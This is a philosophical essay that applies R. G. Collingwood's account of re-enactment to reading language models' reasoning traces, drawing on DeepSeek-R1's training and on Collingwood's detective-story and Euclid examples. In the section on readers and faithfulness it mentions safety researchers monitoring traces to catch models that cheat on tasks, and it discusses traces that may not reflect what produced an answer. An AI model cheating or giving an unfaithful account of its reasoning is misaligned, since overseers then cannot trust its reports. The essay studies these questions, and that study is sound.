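# Reading AI reasoning traces by re-enactment: Collingwood's account of understanding another's thought, applied to language models

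## Collingwood's question and the texts that reasoning models write

Many language models now write out their working before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Readers usually want to know why the model answered as it did, and they naturally read the trace as they would a colleague's notes. They follow the steps, check that each one leads to the next, and conclude that this is how the answer came about. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) had a theory of this kind of reading, which he developed for historians. He called it re-enactment, by which he meant thinking another person's thought again for oneself, from the evidence, while knowing that the thought was theirs. It seems that no one who has written about him since has applied the theory to the traces of language models, so applying it to them needs its own argument.

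Anthropic's *Thinking*, the AI company's guide for programmers who use its Claude models, has an example in which someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The trace names Euclid's algorithm and then gives three lines of arithmetic: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is 7 × 21 exactly. So the answer is 21. A reader who sees why the method works (any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147) can follow those lines and understand why 21 is right. It is less clear whether she also understands why the model wrote "21". Collingwood is useful here because he was strict about what that second kind of understanding requires.

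### Collingwood and *The Idea of History*

Collingwood was a philosopher by profession and spent much of his remaining time on Roman history and archaeology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), he spent his summers from 1912 directing excavations in the north of England, many around Hadrian's Wall, and travelled the country transcribing Roman inscriptions. In 1935 he became Waynflete Professor of Metaphysical Philosophy at Oxford. A series of strokes cut his work short, and he died in January 1943 at 53.

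T. M. Knox, a former pupil of Collingwood's, assembled Collingwood's best-known book, *The Idea of History*, from part of the about 4,000 pages of manuscript that Collingwood left. Oxford University Press published it in 1946. In his introduction to the revised edition (1993), Jan van der Dussen reconstructed how Knox did it. Most of the book comes from lectures that Collingwood gave in 1936. Knox added two essays already in print and some pieces of *The Principles of History*, which Collingwood had begun in 1939 and regarded as the book his whole life had prepared him to write. Where the original pages survive, van der Dussen could show that Knox had joined passages from different years and reworded them in places. *R. G. Collingwood's Philosophy of History* (1947), an early discussion, called the result "an extensive interim report", which seems fair.

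This matters a little for anyone who relies on the exact wording. The passage on the inside and outside of events comes from a lecture that Collingwood published himself in 1936, so the words are his. The chapter with the fullest account of re-enactment comes from the lecture manuscript, most of which is now lost. Collingwood also planned to cover re-enactment in the third chapter of *The Principles of History*, but the manuscript, which was found in the Press's archives and published as Collingwood (1999), contains no reference to the idea. The omission, which its editors discuss, is at least a reason not to treat re-enactment as a finished doctrine.

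In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood holds that to understand a past action is to find the thought it expressed, and that the historian can find that thought only by thinking it again in her own mind. She cannot find it by observing what people did and looking for regularities.

Collingwood explains this by distinguishing the outside of an event, which can be described "in terms of bodies and their movements", from its inside, which can be described only in terms of thought. His example is Julius Caesar crossing the Rubicon, the river past which Roman law forbade a general to bring his army. The outside of the event is a man and his soldiers crossing a river on a certain date, and the inside is Caesar's defiance of the law of the Republic. An action is both together, so a historian who described only the outside would miss what she set out to explain. She has to picture Caesar's situation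 and think for herself what he thought about it and about the ways of dealing with it.

On this view, natural events have no inside, or at least none that scientists need to consider. Collingwood compares an archaeologist digging through the layers of a site with a geologist studying rock layers and their fossils. The two activities look alike, but the archaeologist treats her finds as things people made for a purpose, and so as evidence of how those people thought about their lives, while the geologist treats fossils only as evidence of what happened and when.

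The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Collingwood's distinction between the inside and outside of an event as a metaphor for two ways of explaining what happened, as a response to reasons and norms or as an instance of natural laws. It attributes much of the criticism that Collingwood received to literal readings. Taken literally, "inside" misleadingly suggests a private process in Caesar's head, which the historian would need some sort of telepathy to reach. The metaphorical reading is one interpretation, but it fits the Rubicon well, because any Roman who knew the law could see that Caesar defied it by crossing.

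Collingwood applied the method to recent thought as well as the distant past. He says we find out in the same way what a friend thought when he wrote us a letter, and that a person can find out her own mind on a subject by writing down her ideas and then studying the page "as an historical document". A reasoning trace looks like an even better case. Caesar's historian must work out his deliberation from a river crossing and some ancient books, while the reader of a trace has what looks like the deliberation itself, written down step by step just before the answer. How far the trace really is the deliberation depends on how the text was produced.

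### How a model writes a trace

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces the reasoning trace one token at a time, and then the answer. At each step the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which ordinary users never see.

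In *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026), written for the Canadian AI institute Amii, the computer scientist Alona Fyshe explains why it helps a model to write before it answers. The model performs a set number of operations for each token, so if it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. Intermediate tokens give it more steps and let later steps use the results of earlier ones. Fyshe gives the example of working out from a road map whether there is a route between two cities, which a model can do if it writes out intermediate steps but cannot do reliably if it has to answer immediately.

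The words of a trace affect the reasoning as well as comment on it. Each token is input to every later step, so changing the 147 in the greatest-common-divisor example to 148 might well change the rest of the arithmetic. But later steps also use activations from earlier positions in the text, and a single step can do a fair amount of computation that never appears in words, so the written trace may not contain everything that led to the answer.

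By Collingwood's definition, a model's activations belong on the outside, along with the firing of the neurons in Caesar's brain, because one can describe every activation as a number in an electronic circuit without mentioning a thought. They are on the outside even though they are hidden and the trace is visible. The inside of a model's answer, if it has one, is whatever thought the words express.

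The ability to write long traces comes from training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Stronger models have long since overtaken R1, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that it had been influential among researchers. DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which lets the model make attempts and strengthens whatever earns a reward. The first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for two things, regardless of what its working said: giving a correct final answer, which a program could check, and putting the working between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

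For each question the model made 16 attempts, and each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that, leaving the markers aside, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, a muddled or idle step in a trace that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as a good one. It takes many questions for training to favour the steps that help.

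R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces also grew much longer and began to read like someone thinking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the model has to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the original equation.

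R1-Zero's traces could be hard to read because they mixed English and Chinese in the same passage. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational, human style, and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer traces they can read. So a trace may sound like a person deliberating partly because its developers trained the model to write that way, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence that anything like a person's deliberation produced it.

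### Who reads traces, and what they get to see

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, so a researcher can run it and read every token. This is not possible with the leading commercial models at the end of 2026. Anthropic never returns the raw trace to its customers. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. The three tidy lines about 1071 and 462 are such a summary. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens and offers summaries. It tells programmers that its models may produce anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens for a response.

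People read these texts for different reasons. Programmers want to find out where a model went wrong. OpenAI's reference pages, as quoted in a thread on the company's forum (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*), recommend the summaries for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning. An ordinary user may just want to know whether to trust an answer. Safety researchers read full traces, or have another model read them, to catch a model that is cheating on a task or working towards something its developers would not want. All of these readers rely on some connection between the trace and the answer, but they need different connections. A user can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, whereas a safety researcher needs a trace that is connected with what the model actually did, not just a plausible argument.

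Someone reading a summary is also one step further from the original reasoning. She may be re-thinking an argument that the summarising model put in order, much as a historian may know Caesar's plans only through a later writer who tidied them up.

### Three questions in one

"Why did the model answer like that?" is three questions, and it is easy to answer one and assume you have answered the others.

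Whether a reader can re-think the argument in the trace depends on the text and on her own abilities, and she can find out by trying. She plainly can for the greatest common divisor, but perhaps not for a page of mixed Chinese and English or a proof beyond her mathematics.

A reader can re-think an argument that its writer never thought. If a child copies Euclid's three lines off the blackboard without following them, any reader can re-think the argument, but the thought was the teacher's or Euclid's. The argument in a model's text might likewise be the thought of the people whose writing the model trained on. It might also be the model's own thought, or the reader might be the first to think it. Collingwood's contrast between the archaeologist and the geologist applies here, because a reader who re-thinks a text that expressed no thought has made her own argument rather than recovered someone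 else's.

The argument in a reasoning trace may not be what produced the model's answer. Suppose a student looks up the answer at the back of the book and then writes out a correct derivation. The derivation is her own thinking, but it is not why she put down that answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it describes what led the model to its answer, and a reader cannot measure faithfulness by checking whether the steps make sense.

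Historians seldom need to separate these questions. Nobody doubts that Caesar was a thinker, and Collingwood assumes that the thought the historian recovers is the one that led Caesar to cross the Rubicon. He says that historians mean this thought when they ask for the cause of an action. DeepSeek's equation shows how the questions separate for a model. A reader who does the algebra can find an excellent reason to stop where R1-Zero stopped. Squaring the equation brings in false solutions. The four roots of the new equation always add up to 0, but only one of them solves the original (when a is 3, it is x = 1), so a solver who continued and added up all four would get the sum wrong. The lines that DeepSeek printed do not mention this. *DeepSeek-R1* does report that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at a certain point in training, which rewarded only right answers and the proper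 markers. The reader's reason for the pause is a good one and may be the model's too, but she cannot tell that from the algebra alone.

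## How a historian re-thinks someone else's thought

For Collingwood, a historian who finds a good reason for a step in a text must also satisfy herself that it was the author's reason, often with only a piece of writing as evidence. He uses two examples, a law and a passage of philosophy, to explain what re-thinking the author's thought involves. It takes much more work than following the written argument.

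### An emperor's edict

In the first example, a historian is reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman emperors' laws. She can translate every word, but Collingwood calls this philological knowledge, and it isn't enough to understand the edict as a historian should. She must picture the situation the emperor was trying to deal with as he saw it. Then she must treat the situation as her own and consider the possible courses of action and the reasons for preferring one to the others. She re-enacts the emperor's decision by going through the process by which he made it.

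Collingwood does not pick a particular edict, so suppose that this one forbids tenant farmers to leave the estates where they pay tax. The emperor may have been trying to protect his revenue, though a modern reader is likely to see a harsh law about freedom. Perhaps farmers had been leaving, the estates that lost them could not pay what they owed, and he needed the money for the army on the frontier. The historian can ask what she would do in his position. She could lower the tax, but then the soldiers would go unpaid. She could charge the landowners for the missing men, but she relies on the landowners to collect the tax. She could order a new census, but that would take years and give every official in the province a chance to take bribes. Or she could forbid the farmers to move. After considering these choices, she can see the edict as a decision by someone who had few good options.

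The historian has to picture the situation as the emperor did. If he was wrong about it (perhaps the farmers were dying of plague and hardly anyone was leaving), she has to reason from his mistake and put her better information aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which Collingwood imagines a man who finds it hard to cross some mountains because he is afraid of the devils in them. It is pointless for a historian to object that this is superstition, because the man's belief is as much a part of his situation as the rocks and the snow. Someone reading a trace would likewise have to start from the problem as the model took it. If the model misread 462 as 426, its answer of 3 is correct for the number it used.

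The historian considers the alternatives because a reason for doing something is usually a reason for doing it rather than something else. An edict seldom lists the measures that the emperor rejected, so she has to work them out from what she knows of the period, and she can easily go wrong by including an option that no Roman had. A reader of the greatest-common-divisor trace would likewise think of other methods that the model could have used, such as factoring both numbers into primes, and ask why it might use Euclid's instead.

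Seeing the reasons for the choice does not mean agreeing with it. In *'The Idea of History' Revisited*, a defence of Collingwood's main doctrines, Boucher (2023) stresses that re-enactment is critical throughout. The historian brings her own knowledge to the thought she is re-thinking, judges its worth and tries to correct its errors. Collingwood says that it is self-contradictory to try to discover what Plato thought without asking whether it is true. This seems to conflict with the example of the devils, where asking about truth was the historian's mistake. I think the two are compatible, because following an argument involves noticing whether each step holds, and a historian who misses a bad step will never ask why it looked like a good one. But she should not stop once she has judged the step. A reader of a trace would likewise have to do the sums herself and, where one fails, ask how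 it could have seemed right.

The historian has found one sensible line of reasoning that leads to the edict, but there may be others. Perhaps the emperor cared little about revenue and wanted to please the great landowners, who were losing their labourers to one another. She can re-think that decision just as easily, and it leads to the same edict. She can't tell from the three steps which of the two decisions was his.

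### The question behind the answer

The second example is a passage by an ancient philosopher. Again, knowing the language is only the start. Collingwood says the reader must see what problem the philosopher is trying to solve, think it out for herself, see what solutions are possible, and see why he chose his. The procedure is the same as with the edict, but identifying the problem tends to be harder. Collingwood calls this the common difficulty in practice. Thinkers are generally careful to set out their steps, but they write for contemporaries who already know the problem, so they may never state it.

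This account rests on what Collingwood called the logic of question and answer, whose main claim is that a statement has a definite meaning, and is true or false, only as the answer to some question. A reader who gets the question wrong will therefore misunderstand the statement, even if she understands all its words. Boucher applies the idea to objects as well. A lump of iron with a sharp edge may be somebody's answer to the question of what would best cut wood for the fire. We can tell just by looking at a carved image that a person made it, but we do not understand it until we know what its maker wanted it for, such as worship.

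Boucher also describes what is probably the most useful part of the theory, that two statements contradict each other only if they answer the same question. A critic who accuses an author of contradicting himself therefore has to know which question the author was answering each time. The user's prompt usually states the main question a trace answers, but each line also answers a smaller one. For example, "the answer is 7" does not contradict "the answer is 21" if 7 is the number of times that 21 goes into 147.

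Questions in turn rest on presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Collingwood's *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). "This is a clothes line" answers the question "What is that thing for?", which presupposes that the thing is for something. Asking what a line in a trace is for likewise presupposes that the line is for something.

To find a question that the author never wrote down, a reader seems to need some evidence of it apart from the author's answer. If she works back from the answer alone, she may take the problem to be whatever the argument happens to solve, and then no author ever fails. A botched proof that all triangles have some property becomes a successful proof about the few triangles for which it works. Collingwood says that without knowing the problem she has no criterion for judging the work. He finds evidence of the problem in the study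 of influences. He thinks this study is worthwhile when scholars look for how Socrates's conclusions created problems for Plato, or Descartes's for Newton, but futile when they merely look for points on which two thinkers agree.

Collingwood does not require the historian to know everything about the occasion of a thought. He admits that he does not know whose doctrines Plato was attacking in the *Theaetetus* when he argued against the view that knowledge is merely sensation, or how their supporters argued for them. He still claims to follow Plato's argument by arguing it through for himself. So he needs to know Plato's question, but not the conversation in which it came up. That seems right as a rule, although the line can be hard to draw, since an argument against a particular opponent may rely on something that only this opponent had granted. Similarly, a reader of a trace would have to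 know what question the model was working on at each point, but might not need to know everything else in the model's input.

### Evidence and testimony

In "Historical Evidence", a chapter of *The Idea of History* that he wrote in 1939 for *The Principles of History*, Collingwood says that if anyone gives a historian a ready-made answer to her question, she must reject it as an answer. This applies even if her informant is a learned colleague, an eyewitness, or "the man who did it himself", and even if she doesn't suspect him of lying or being mistaken. If she takes his word, he has done her thinking for her, and she cannot show anyone the grounds for what she believes.

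Collingwood accepts that in ordinary life we constantly and rightly take people's word, and he leaves open that we may sometimes gain knowledge that way. He only denies that it is historical knowledge. "I remember writing to so-and-so last week" is a statement of memory. If the speaker can also produce the reply, he is arguing from evidence, and his statement is then historical.

Collingwood calls history that depends on taking people's word "scissors-and-paste" history. The historian picks a subject, collects what participants and witnesses said about it, cuts out the useful statements and joins them into a story. Where two witnesses disagree, she drops one. From the seventeenth century onwards, historians worked out principles for deciding which witnesses to believe. Collingwood thinks they were still using scissors and paste, because they decided only whether to keep each statement.

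Collingwood's first complaint about the method is that a historian who uses it can never learn anything her witnesses did not choose to tell her. His second is that judging a witness reliable proves little, because an honest and well-informed person may still be wrong in a particular case, and anything the historian infers from the statement is equally insecure. He compares her to a farmer who borrows his neighbour's cow and does not own the calf she has in his field. Someone who accepts the reason given in a trace because the model is generally reliable has the same problem, since the reason may be wrong this time, and so may anything she concludes from it.

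Collingwood thinks the historian should ask what a statement means. She has to know what the speaker meant by it, but she also wants to know what she can learn about her subject from the fact that this person said it and meant it. For example, the claims stamped on Roman coins are often closer to propaganda than to fact, so they are unreliable as testimony, but they are excellent evidence for anyone studying propaganda.

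Collingwood illustrates the method with a detective story. Someone has stabbed John Doe, a blackmailer, in the back at his desk. The rector's daughter from next door rushes into the police station and says she did it. The village constable does not believe her, since the killer needed strength and some knowledge of anatomy, and a guilty person would probably not hurry to confess. A scissors-and-paste historian would discard her statement, but the constable asks why she is lying. He reasons that she must be shielding someone, most likely her boyfriend, Richard Roe, a medical student who spent the night at the rectory. The constable has learned from a false confession that she suspects Richard. His evidence is the fact that she confessed, which he knows on his own authority because he heard her.

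Although Collingwood does not put it this way, the constable is re-enacting a thought. He re-thinks the girl's decision to confess. She believes Richard is in danger, sees that a confession might save him, and makes one. The constable cannot re-think the murder she describes, because she did not commit it. The thought behind a statement can be quite different from the thought the statement reports. A reader who treated a trace as evidence would therefore ask why the model produced this text, and allow that the reason may appear nowhere in it.

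The constable is so pleased with his discovery that he forgets to ask who killed John Doe. Inspector Jenkins of Scotland Yard breaks that question into smaller ones. Did Richard do it? His tracks in the garden show that he was still near the rectory when the rain began, but there is no mud on Doe's floor, and a killer who finds his victim leaning forward over a desk does not stop to take off his shoes. The inspector concludes that it was not Richard. Then why did Richard go out in a thunderstorm, and why won't he explain himself? Perhaps he saw somebody from his window. Who could cross that garden in the dark and leave no tracks? Someone who knew it well could keep to the grass. The inspector begins to suspect the rector and imagines his night in detail, from the wet paint on Doe's garden gate to the problem of what to do with a stained jacket in a house full of women.

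The inspector now has a complete re-enactment, but he calls it "a pretty story" and asks how he can tell whether it is true. If it is, there should be ashes and metal buttons from a pair of gloves in the rectory dustbin, and there may be paint on a jacket that the rain has ruined. He looks, and finds both. The same kind of check could help decide between the two explanations of the emperor's edict. If the emperor was worried about revenue, he should have written often to officials about tax arrears in the same years; if he was obliging the landowners, he should have favoured them in other ways too. A reader who had worked out how a model could have reached its answer would likewise have to ask what else she should expect to find if the model really did reach it that way.

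The inspector's evidence includes the shape of a chair and the absence of mud. Collingwood argues that nobody could have listed such things in advance, because each became evidence only when someone had a question that it helped to answer. He sides with Hercule Poirot, Agatha Christie's detective, against the kind of investigator who crawls about the floor collecting anything that might turn out to be a clue. The order of the questions also matters, since most of them make sense only after an earlier one has an answer. A reader faced with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning would do better to decide what she wants to know before she starts than to read it all and hope that something strikes her.

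He also claims that a historian who works this way can prove her conclusion as firmly as a mathematician can, which seems to me to go too far. He says a court settles for less because it has to give its verdict at once, but more time would not turn the inspector's case into a proof. Another member of the household could have borrowed the rector's gloves and jacket, and further clues would make this less likely without ruling it out. The method is still a good one even if it gives only a well-supported conclusion, and a reader of a trace should expect no more than that.

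### Memoirs and old letters

The rule against taking a person's word applies even to one's own memory. Collingwood imagines someone writing a strictly historical account of his own life. He rereads his letters and revisits places he used to go until he can picture himself as a young man, pacing a garden after dark and struggling with some idea. He may even remember the wind and the smell of the flowers. But such memories are a poor guide to what the idea was, and if he trusts them he will probably write down something that occurred to him later. Politicians writing their memoirs remember the emotions of a crisis very well, but they describe the policy they supported at the time using ideas they came to years afterwards.

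People can misreport their own past reasoning without being dishonest. Collingwood's explanation is that a thought, unlike a feeling, does not belong entirely to the moment when someone has it. We can take it up again later, and when we do, we tend to bring it into line with what we think now. This is slightly awkward for him, because re-enactment depends on the same ability to revive old thoughts that makes people unreliable about their own reasoning.

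The only remedy he offers is evidence, which can be a letter or book the person wrote at the time, a picture he painted, something he did, or a recollection, his own or someone else's, of something he said. The last of these relies on memory again, which Collingwood presumably allows because a person can remember his words without having to reconstruct the thinking behind them. Suppose a minister writes in his memoirs that he opposed a war on principle from the start, but in a letter he sent that week he complained only about the cost. The letter is the better guide to what he was arguing, though it does not show that he had no principles. With enough such evidence, a man can establish that he once thought something he has no memory of thinking. Collingwood adds that a historian with the same kind of evidence could do this for him just as well, so at this stage the original thinker has no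 advantage. By this reasoning, anyone who wants to know how a model reached its answer should prefer the trace to an explanation she asks for afterwards, though a text from the time is free only of hindsight and may mislead her in other ways.

### What the reader has to bring

Good evidence does not help a reader who cannot re-think the thought it points to. Collingwood says that we may own everything an author wrote and still not understand him unless we come to his works with an experience "sufficiently like his own" for his thoughts to find a place in it. He also says that the gap between the historian and the past has to be bridged from both ends: the thought must be one that somebody can revive, and the historian's mind must be able to revive it. He means that she has to be the right person to study this particular thought, not that she needs a special temperament or training in technique.

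Collingwood never says how much like the thinker a historian must be. It cannot be very much, since historians who have never ruled can write about emperors. He accepts that we shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, but he does not count this against our knowledge of what Epicurus thought. To re-think the emperor's edict, it probably helps to have had to decide something with too little money and unreliable subordinates, and many head teachers have more experience of this than most scholars do. To re-think one of Euclid's theorems, it helps to have done some geometry. On this reading, a person would not need to resemble a language model to read its trace, but she would need some practice with the kind of problem it was working on.

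The preparation can also change. According to Collingwood, a historian may get nothing from a subject at one time of life but be able to enter into it later, perhaps because she has deliberately trained herself. Ways of thinking can put her off because they are strange to her, or because she knows them too well and wants to get away from them. Generations differ in the same way, and find meaning in parts of the past that meant nothing to their parents.

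If a historian writes about a thought she cannot re-think, perhaps because it falls in "her period" and she feels she ought to cover it, she can only repeat the names, dates and stock descriptions that are known from the outside. Collingwood calls these "dry bones". He grants that they may be useful, and that they may one day become history, when someone can think the thought as both her own and the original thinker's.

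It is arguably worse when a reader lacks the preparation and does not notice. The constable in the detective story briefly considers whether the girl might be shielding her father, the rector, but dismisses the idea with "fancy the rector!" because he cannot imagine a clergyman as a suspect. He happens to be right about whom the girl suspects, but the rector is the murderer. A historian left with dry bones can at least see that something is missing, but the constable's story makes complete sense to him. A reader who lacks the mathematics in a trace can still list its steps and copy out the conclusion, and she will be safer if she recognises that this is all she has done.

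## Whether two thinkers can have the same thought

Suppose a reader with the necessary preparation works through one of Euclid's proofs until she sees that it is right. Collingwood says that she is then performing the same act of thinking that Euclid performed more than two thousand years ago, though most people would say that she only has a similar thought. He argues for his claim at length because he thinks history depends on it. If the reader's thought were only similar to Euclid's, she would know her own mind and be guessing about his.

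Collingwood's example is the theorem that an isosceles triangle, which has two equal sides, also has two equal angles at its base. A short proof, given by Pappus about six hundred years after Euclid, compares the triangle with its own mirror image. If the corners are A, B and C, with AB equal to AC, the triangle can be read as ABC or as ACB. AB in the first reading matches AC in the second, AC matches AB, and the angle at A is the same in both. The two readings therefore match in every side and angle, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. Euclid's own proof is longer, because he extends the equal sides beyond the base and compares two pairs of triangles.

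### Euclid's act and the reader's

Collingwood imagines an objector who separates an act of thinking from its object. When the reader sees that the angles are equal, the object of her thought is the same truth that Euclid saw. But her act of thinking can't be his, because a different person performs it at a different time. The objector adds that repeating Euclid's act would only teach her about triangles. To know that Euclid knew the theorem, she has to think about Euclid.

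Collingwood answers in steps:

1. Someone who thinks "the angles are equal" for five seconds performs one act of thought.
2. If her attention wanders for three seconds and she then comes back to the thought, she takes up the same act again.
3. If three seconds make no difference, neither do two thousand years.
4. It makes no difference either if the person who takes up the act is someone else.
5. So a reader who understands the theorem performs Euclid's act.

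Collingwood defends step 1 by asking how many acts there would be if there were more than one. Five, ten or twenty would be equally arbitrary, because nothing in the thought marks off one second from the next. He defends step 2 by pointing out that time separates the fifth second from the first even when the thinker never pauses, and he says that what she does in between can't matter.

However, the same reasoning applies to a toothache. A five-second toothache is one pain, nobody can say how many shorter pains it contains, and if it stops and starts again, we say it has come back. Yet Collingwood insists that a feeling can't come back, and that at most we have another one like it. So he needs a further premise, that thoughts are not tied to the moment they occur in the way feelings are.

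Collingwood says that an act of thinking can outlast the time when it first happens and revive later. Archimedes had his idea about specific gravity at a definite time, in the bath, but on this view his act of thinking it could revive after that. Collingwood's reason is that thinking can't be just one more item in a stream of feelings. A creature with only feelings might fear a fire after a burn, but it could not remember the burn or recognise the fire as a fire, because it would have to hold past and present together and compare them. This is suggestive, but it shows only that a thought can be about more than one time. A diarist can compare this year with last year in an entry she writes in one evening.

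Step 2 is easier to accept when something links the two occasions. Chess players who stop for the night and continue in the morning are playing one game, because they start from the position they left. Memory provides the link when a thinker returns to her own thought, and perhaps the book does when a reader takes up Euclid's. But Collingwood doesn't require a link. He allows that a person may perform an act of thought without knowing that someone performed it before her. A schoolgirl who has never heard of Euclid and works out the theorem alone would then be performing his act, although she isn't resuming anything. She and Euclid share only the theorem and the reasoning, or only the theorem if she finds Pappus's proof instead.

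On step 4, Collingwood says that he and Euclid are not "two different typewriters". Two typewriters that each print an "a" perform acts of the same kind, but never the same act. He thinks the objector pictures minds this way, as equipment that exists apart from what it does. Collingwood holds that a mind is simply the whole of its activities, so objecting that Euclid's act belongs to a different set of activities only repeats that Euclid was a different person. He asks why, if the same act can occur twice within one person's activities, it can't occur once in each of two people's. This is a fair reply, because the objector has given no reason why it can't. But it doesn't settle whether two people can perform the same act, although Collingwood writes as if it does.

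In his typewriter remark, Collingwood assumes that typewriters don't think and uses them only to show what minds are not like. The remark is therefore a poor argument against language models, even though they are also machines that produce text. The comparison also fits them rather badly. A company runs the same model on thousands of computers, and any two that receive the same prompt and pick the same tokens perform the same calculation. The computers are separate machines, like the typewriters, but the calculation is the same in a sense that doesn't depend on which computer performs it. If that were enough to make two acts the same act, this kind of sameness would not be special to minds, and Collingwood would have to say what thinking adds to calculating.

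Collingwood has one more argument, probably his best. An objector who says that the reader's act of thought is different from Euclid's must go through each in turn to compare them, so he has to repeat Euclid's act in order to deny that anyone can. This works against someone who says that Euclid reasoned differently, because that person must know how Euclid reasoned, but it doesn't work against someone who only counts the acts as two, since we can tell that there are two coins without comparing their designs.

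Collingwood concludes that anyone who rejects his view must believe that his own mind is the only one there is. That seems too quick, because a historian might know another person's thought by having a similar one and checking it against the evidence. Collingwood dismisses this as a copy theory of knowledge, on which the mind has only a copy of the thing known. But the inspector in his detective story could not compare his reconstruction with the rector's actual night either, so he checked it by looking in the dustbin for buttons. The argument from Euclid makes a good case that a reader must go through a proof herself to understand it, and that it can be the same proof when she does, but a much weaker case that her act of thinking and Euclid's are the same act.

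### Knowing that the thought is someone else's

Another objection is that even if the reader can perform Euclid's act, she may have no way to know that it is his, because once she thinks the thought, it is her own and happening now. Collingwood finds versions of this objection in Michael Oakeshott, who held that historians arrange their own present experience as though it were past, and in Benedetto Croce, who called all history contemporary history.

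Collingwood accepts half of the objection. The schoolgirl who works out the theorem alone is not doing history, because a historian must know that she is re-thinking somebody's thought. But he thinks a historian can know this. He replies that the objector contradicts himself by claiming to know that re-enactment happens while saying that nobody can know it. The objector could instead claim only that it may happen, just as two people looking at a blade of grass may have the same sensation of green and never be able to find out. Collingwood answers that the cases differ because, on the objector's view, the re-enactment would itself prevent us from knowing about it. He thinks this is true only of errors and illusions. That seems wrong, because someone absorbed in a novel can't know at that moment that she is absorbed, yet she is under no illusion.

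His longer reply, that the objector treats thoughts as if they were feelings, is better. A person can feel anger without recognising it as his own, and may even attribute it to his neighbours. But a person can think and know what he is thinking. When critics say that one of his old philosophical inquiries contains a false step, Collingwood goes through the reasoning again to look for it. He is thinking it now, and he knows that he thought it before. A reader can likewise think through another person's reasoning while knowing whose it was, just as a pianist can play a song while knowing that Schubert wrote it.

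A pianist playing a Schubert song knows it is his from the name on the score. The song would feel the same under her fingers if one of his friends had written it. Similarly, a reader can't tell from going through an argument whose it is, or whether anyone thought it before her. Collingwood relies on evidence for that, so his answer is only as strong as the evidence, whether she is reading a book or a model's trace.

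Collingwood also considers Thomas Becket, the archbishop killed in 1170. If a mind is nothing but its activities, a historian who performs Becket's activities seems to become Becket, which is absurd. Collingwood replies that she doesn't "simply" become him, because she knows that she is her present self re-enacting his thought. This is true of historians, but he still has to grant that in a sense she is Becket, because his answer about typewriters required a mind to be no more than its activities. He could have said more plainly that the historian re-thinks a few of Becket's thoughts among thousands of her own, and has none of his feelings.

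### What a reader cannot repeat

Collingwood thinks a reader can perform the same act of thought as the original thinker, but can't repeat everything about it. Every act of thought occurs at some time, among the thinker's other thoughts, emotions and sensations. He calls its presence in those surroundings its immediacy, and nobody can re-enact that. The person who first discovers a truth may be shocked by it, relieved to have solved a puzzle, or pleased to have beaten a rival. Later readers who think the same truth can't repeat that first occasion.

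Collingwood counts other thoughts, as well as feelings, as part of a thought's context. A pupil who sees that the two angles are equal may be cold, hungry and bored. He may also be thinking that his teacher believes the theorem, or that the triangle's three angles add up to 180 degrees. Euclid, Collingwood suggests, may have been thinking that the theorem would help him prove that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle. (A line from the centre of the semicircle to the vertex of that angle splits the triangle into two isosceles triangles.) A reader can understand the theorem about isosceles triangles without knowing whether Euclid had this in mind.

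Collingwood defends the claim that two thinkers can have the same thought against two opposite views. Some philosophers held that a thought's identity depends on its full context, so taking it out of that context falsifies it. He replies that they could then never criticise a rival's doctrine, because it would become a different doctrine as soon as they thought about it. Others held that thoughts are separate items with no real context. On that view, he says, that Euclid thought something is a bare fact, like the presence of a sheet of paper on a table, and we could only take somebody's word for it.

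Collingwood uses Plato's *Theaetetus* to show how a thought can have a context and still remain the same thought in a different one. If his thought when he reads the dialogue is not Plato's, he is wrong about what Plato thought. But if it doesn't differ from Plato's at all, he must have forgotten everything else he knows, and he couldn't judge it. His solution is that the two thoughts differ in their immediacy but share what he calls their mediation, which is the argument from its premises through its steps to its conclusion. Collingwood can't reconstruct the discussion Plato was part of, so he follows the argument with modern versions of the view Plato opposed in mind. If he found a fallacy in it, he would still be refuting Plato's own argument.

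This gives a reader a fairly usable rule, that whatever the argument depends on belongs to the thought and anything else belongs to its immediacy. But Collingwood says that following Plato's argument is the same act as Plato's, and then describes what is the same by listing premises, steps and a conclusion, so it's not obvious why he needs acts at all.

### Content or act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Collingwood, last revised in January 2026, interprets him as saying that a historian re-enacts propositional content, meaning what someone thinks as distinct from her act of thinking it. If Jane and Jim both go through "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal", there are two acts of thinking but only one thought, because the content is the same. This interpretation groups acts of thinking with sensations and feelings, which pass and don't return.

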